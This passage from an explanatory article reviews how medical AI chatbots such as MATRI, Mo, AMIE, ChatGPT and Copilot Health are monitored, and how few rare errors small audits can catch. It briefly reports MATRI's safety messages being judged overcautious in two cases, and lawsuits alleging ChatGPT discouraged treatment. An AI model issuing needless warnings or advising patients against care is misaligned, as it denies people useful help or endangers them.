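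The trial showed no significant benefit, though it doesn't rule out a modest one. The researchers had designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Reviewers attributed none of the 6 deaths and 27 hospital admissions to the tool. However, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* cites simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. This trial had about 9,000, so its results are reassuring about common harms but provide little evidence about rare ones.

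A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. This review left out visits without a red alert.

### Reviewing conversations weekly, within minutes or live

Human reviewers have checked conversations in three services with real patients, either live or afterwards. MATRI's team reviews conversations every week. At Alan, a French health insurer, a doctor rated each message from the chatbot Mo soon after the patient received it. When Google tested its medical interviewing chatbot AMIE in a Boston clinic, a doctor watched every conversation live.

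| Service | Reviewer | Timing | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MATRI** | Project team | Once a week | No overall error rate |
| **Mo** | General practitioner on duty | Within 15 minutes of each message | 45 of 1,265 messages rated poor, 3 hidden |
| **AMIE** | Internist on a video call | During the conversation | No stops in 100 conversations, 3 remarks to patients |

MATRI's chatbot launched on WhatsApp in January 2026, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and passages from maternal health guidelines. Each week the team removes greetings and duplicates from the stored conversations. Reviewers then look for missed emergencies, needless warnings, failed searches, lost context and slow replies, and recommend changes to the system. Jha and colleagues don't use the reviews to calculate an error rate, because clinicians haven't confirmed the labels and the procedure has changed as new problems appeared.

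MATRI relies on automatic checks to catch urgent cases. Fixed rules and a similarity search screen each question before the model answers, and another check looks for signs of an emergency after it answers. In tests before the launch, the system escalated 131 of 135 immediate emergencies and 108 of 135 cases that needed care the same day. It also escalated 24 of 180 cases that needed neither. More than half of the escalations came from the check after the answer, so screening the question alone would have missed many of them. These tests used GPT-4-Turbo, and the results may differ with the model now in use.

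Of 781 questions from real users, 17 triggered a prepared safety message. Three experts reviewed those 17 and agreed with the system's decision to send the message in 15 cases, but considered it overcautious in the other two. Their review doesn't show how many emergencies the system missed among the other 764 questions.

The weekly reviewers may have many messages to read. In a randomized pilot of about 30,000 people, those given MATRI sent 17,011 substantive messages in their first two weeks. That was 1.57 times as many per person as in the group given an older question-answering system. Jha and colleagues stress that this measures engagement, not health.

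The doctors who monitored Mo, a medical chatbot, had much less to read. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) studied the service for three weeks in September and October 2024. Mo used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It excluded 41% of conversations at the start because they involved administrative questions or signs of mental distress. In the rest, half of the patients could choose to talk to Mo first. A doctor could hide any message but then had to take over the conversation. In every case, a doctor had to contact the patient at the end.

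The doctors rated 3.6% of Mo's messages as poor and hid three. The researchers report that the hidden messages caused no harm. But patients typically replied to Mo in about a minute, so in the 15 minutes a review could take, they could read a bad message, respond to it and receive several more. The final contact with a doctor was probably the more important safeguard, since most people would still be deciding what to do.

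After each of the 298 completed conversations, the doctor in charge also looked for inaccuracies. The doctors found at least one in about 5% of the conversations, and one conversation contained an error that the doctor considered potentially dangerous. Only one doctor normally rated each conversation, so nobody knows how many errors the doctors overlooked. Alan funded the study and employed five of its six authors.

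AMIE had the closest supervision. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had it interview 100 patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment, between April and November 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5. The supervising doctor had to stop the conversation if any of four things happened:

- someone seemed at immediate risk of harm
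- the conversation caused the patient significant distress
- the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop.

No supervisor stopped a conversation. Supervisors discussed an issue with a patient three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was upcoming.

The absence of stops is encouraging but doesn't show that dangerous conversations are very rare. If 3% of such conversations required a stop, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97^100). The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. AMIE wrote treatment plans, but the researchers kept these from patients, so the supervisors weren't testing whether its full plans were safe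 to follow.

Live supervision is practical for a first trial but not for a popular chatbot, because a doctor has to watch each conversation from start to finish. Reviewing a sample takes less of doctors' time, but the sample has to be large to find rare errors. If one message in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, a review of 1,265 messages, the number Mo sent, would have a 72% chance of including at least one such error. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 messages. Small audits are likely to find only common problems. Korom and colleagues mention that Penda checked 100 random cases soon after introducing the first version of AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues later measured a 2.5% rate of major safety concerns. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases would have an 8% chance of finding none.

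### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google disclose

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company runs automatic monitors on this traffic to flag possible factual errors. In June 2026 it announced that the share of health responses with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months.

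The 71% fall in the share of flagged answers is a more relevant measure than a benchmark score because it comes from real conversations. But OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, the monitors' accuracy or the standard they apply. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 0.1% to 0.029%. If each user received one answer a week, about 6.7 million answers a week would still be flagged in the first case and about 67,000 in the second. Without knowing the monitors' accuracy, outsiders can't tell how many of the flagged answers were wrong. The fall could also partly reflect a change in the questions people ask.

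OpenAI's other figures don't come from live conversations. Its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example responses, which the company uses to write grading criteria. In a separate comparison, physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written without AI. Neither the reviews nor the comparison measures how many wrong answers reach users or what happens to those users afterwards.

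Outside researchers can test a medical chatbot, but they usually have to invent the patients. After Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underestimated some emergencies, an OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". That may be true, and OpenAI is best placed to show it because it has the real conversations. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who did not take part in the study, says that independent evaluation should be routine.

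Microsoft launched Copilot Health in March 2026. The company's clinical team has verified health organizations in 50 countries, and the assistant favors information from them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* mentions monitoring and incident response, an outside panel of more than 230 physicians, and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI. Microsoft later stated that the product has guardrails against health misinformation.

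These measures may well improve the answers, but none shows how often the answers are wrong. The certificate, for example, covers Microsoft's management of AI, not the accuracy of individual statements. According to Fortune (2026), Google had not announced a dedicated set of health features for its Gemini chatbot when Copilot Health launched. The AMIE results come from a supervised research system and can't replace monitoring of how Gemini answers health questions.

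### Thousands of medical GPTs with few ratings

OpenAI lets outside developers publish customized versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, in an online store. Ogundoyin and colleagues searched the store in January 2026 and found 6,233 medical GPTs, including 690 published by a single author. User feedback is a poor way to monitor most medical GPTs in the store, since 91% had no ratings and 86% had fewer than 100 conversations.

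The researchers tested 1,500 of these GPTs: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. They asked each one the same medical exam question five times, and a language-model judge scored the answers for factual accuracy. Between 25% and 30% of the GPTs scored below 0.8 out of 1. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03) or with reviews (between −0.04 and 0.07).

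One exam question isn't enough to measure a GPT's general accuracy. Some low scores may be due to chance, especially if many of the GPTs run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. Chance variation would also weaken the correlations, even if users could tell good GPTs from bad ones to some extent. The survey is stronger evidence that most medical GPTs get almost no public scrutiny than of their error rates.

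### Rules and lawsuits

US regulation leaves much of this monitoring to the companies. On January 6, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support software and general wellness devices, according to Digital Health Insights. The revision loosened requirements for some AI products but did not directly address consumer health chatbots. ChatGPT Health launched the next day. The looser rules allow more AI health tools to reach consumers without prior FDA review, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*.

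Monitoring matters more when a chatbot gets less review before launch. Agweyu and colleagues argue in their safety study that health systems should monitor AI tools continuously, as they do new drugs, because companies often update their models and performance can drift. An error rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. The researchers also doubt that developers will accept the extra work unless regulators require it.

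Some states may act first. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a draft bill in Utah that would require providers to tell patients when they use certain AI systems and would settle who is legally responsible for harmful errors. Developers, doctors and health care organizations could all be liable. Liability could give companies a reason to look for errors even without a specific duty to monitor.

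Two lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. In July, a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She died after gradually reducing her medication, and the family alleges that the chatbot's advice was inaccurate and dangerous. Neither filing proves that ChatGPT caused the harm. If the cases proceed, the courts may be able to examine the full conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case never saw.
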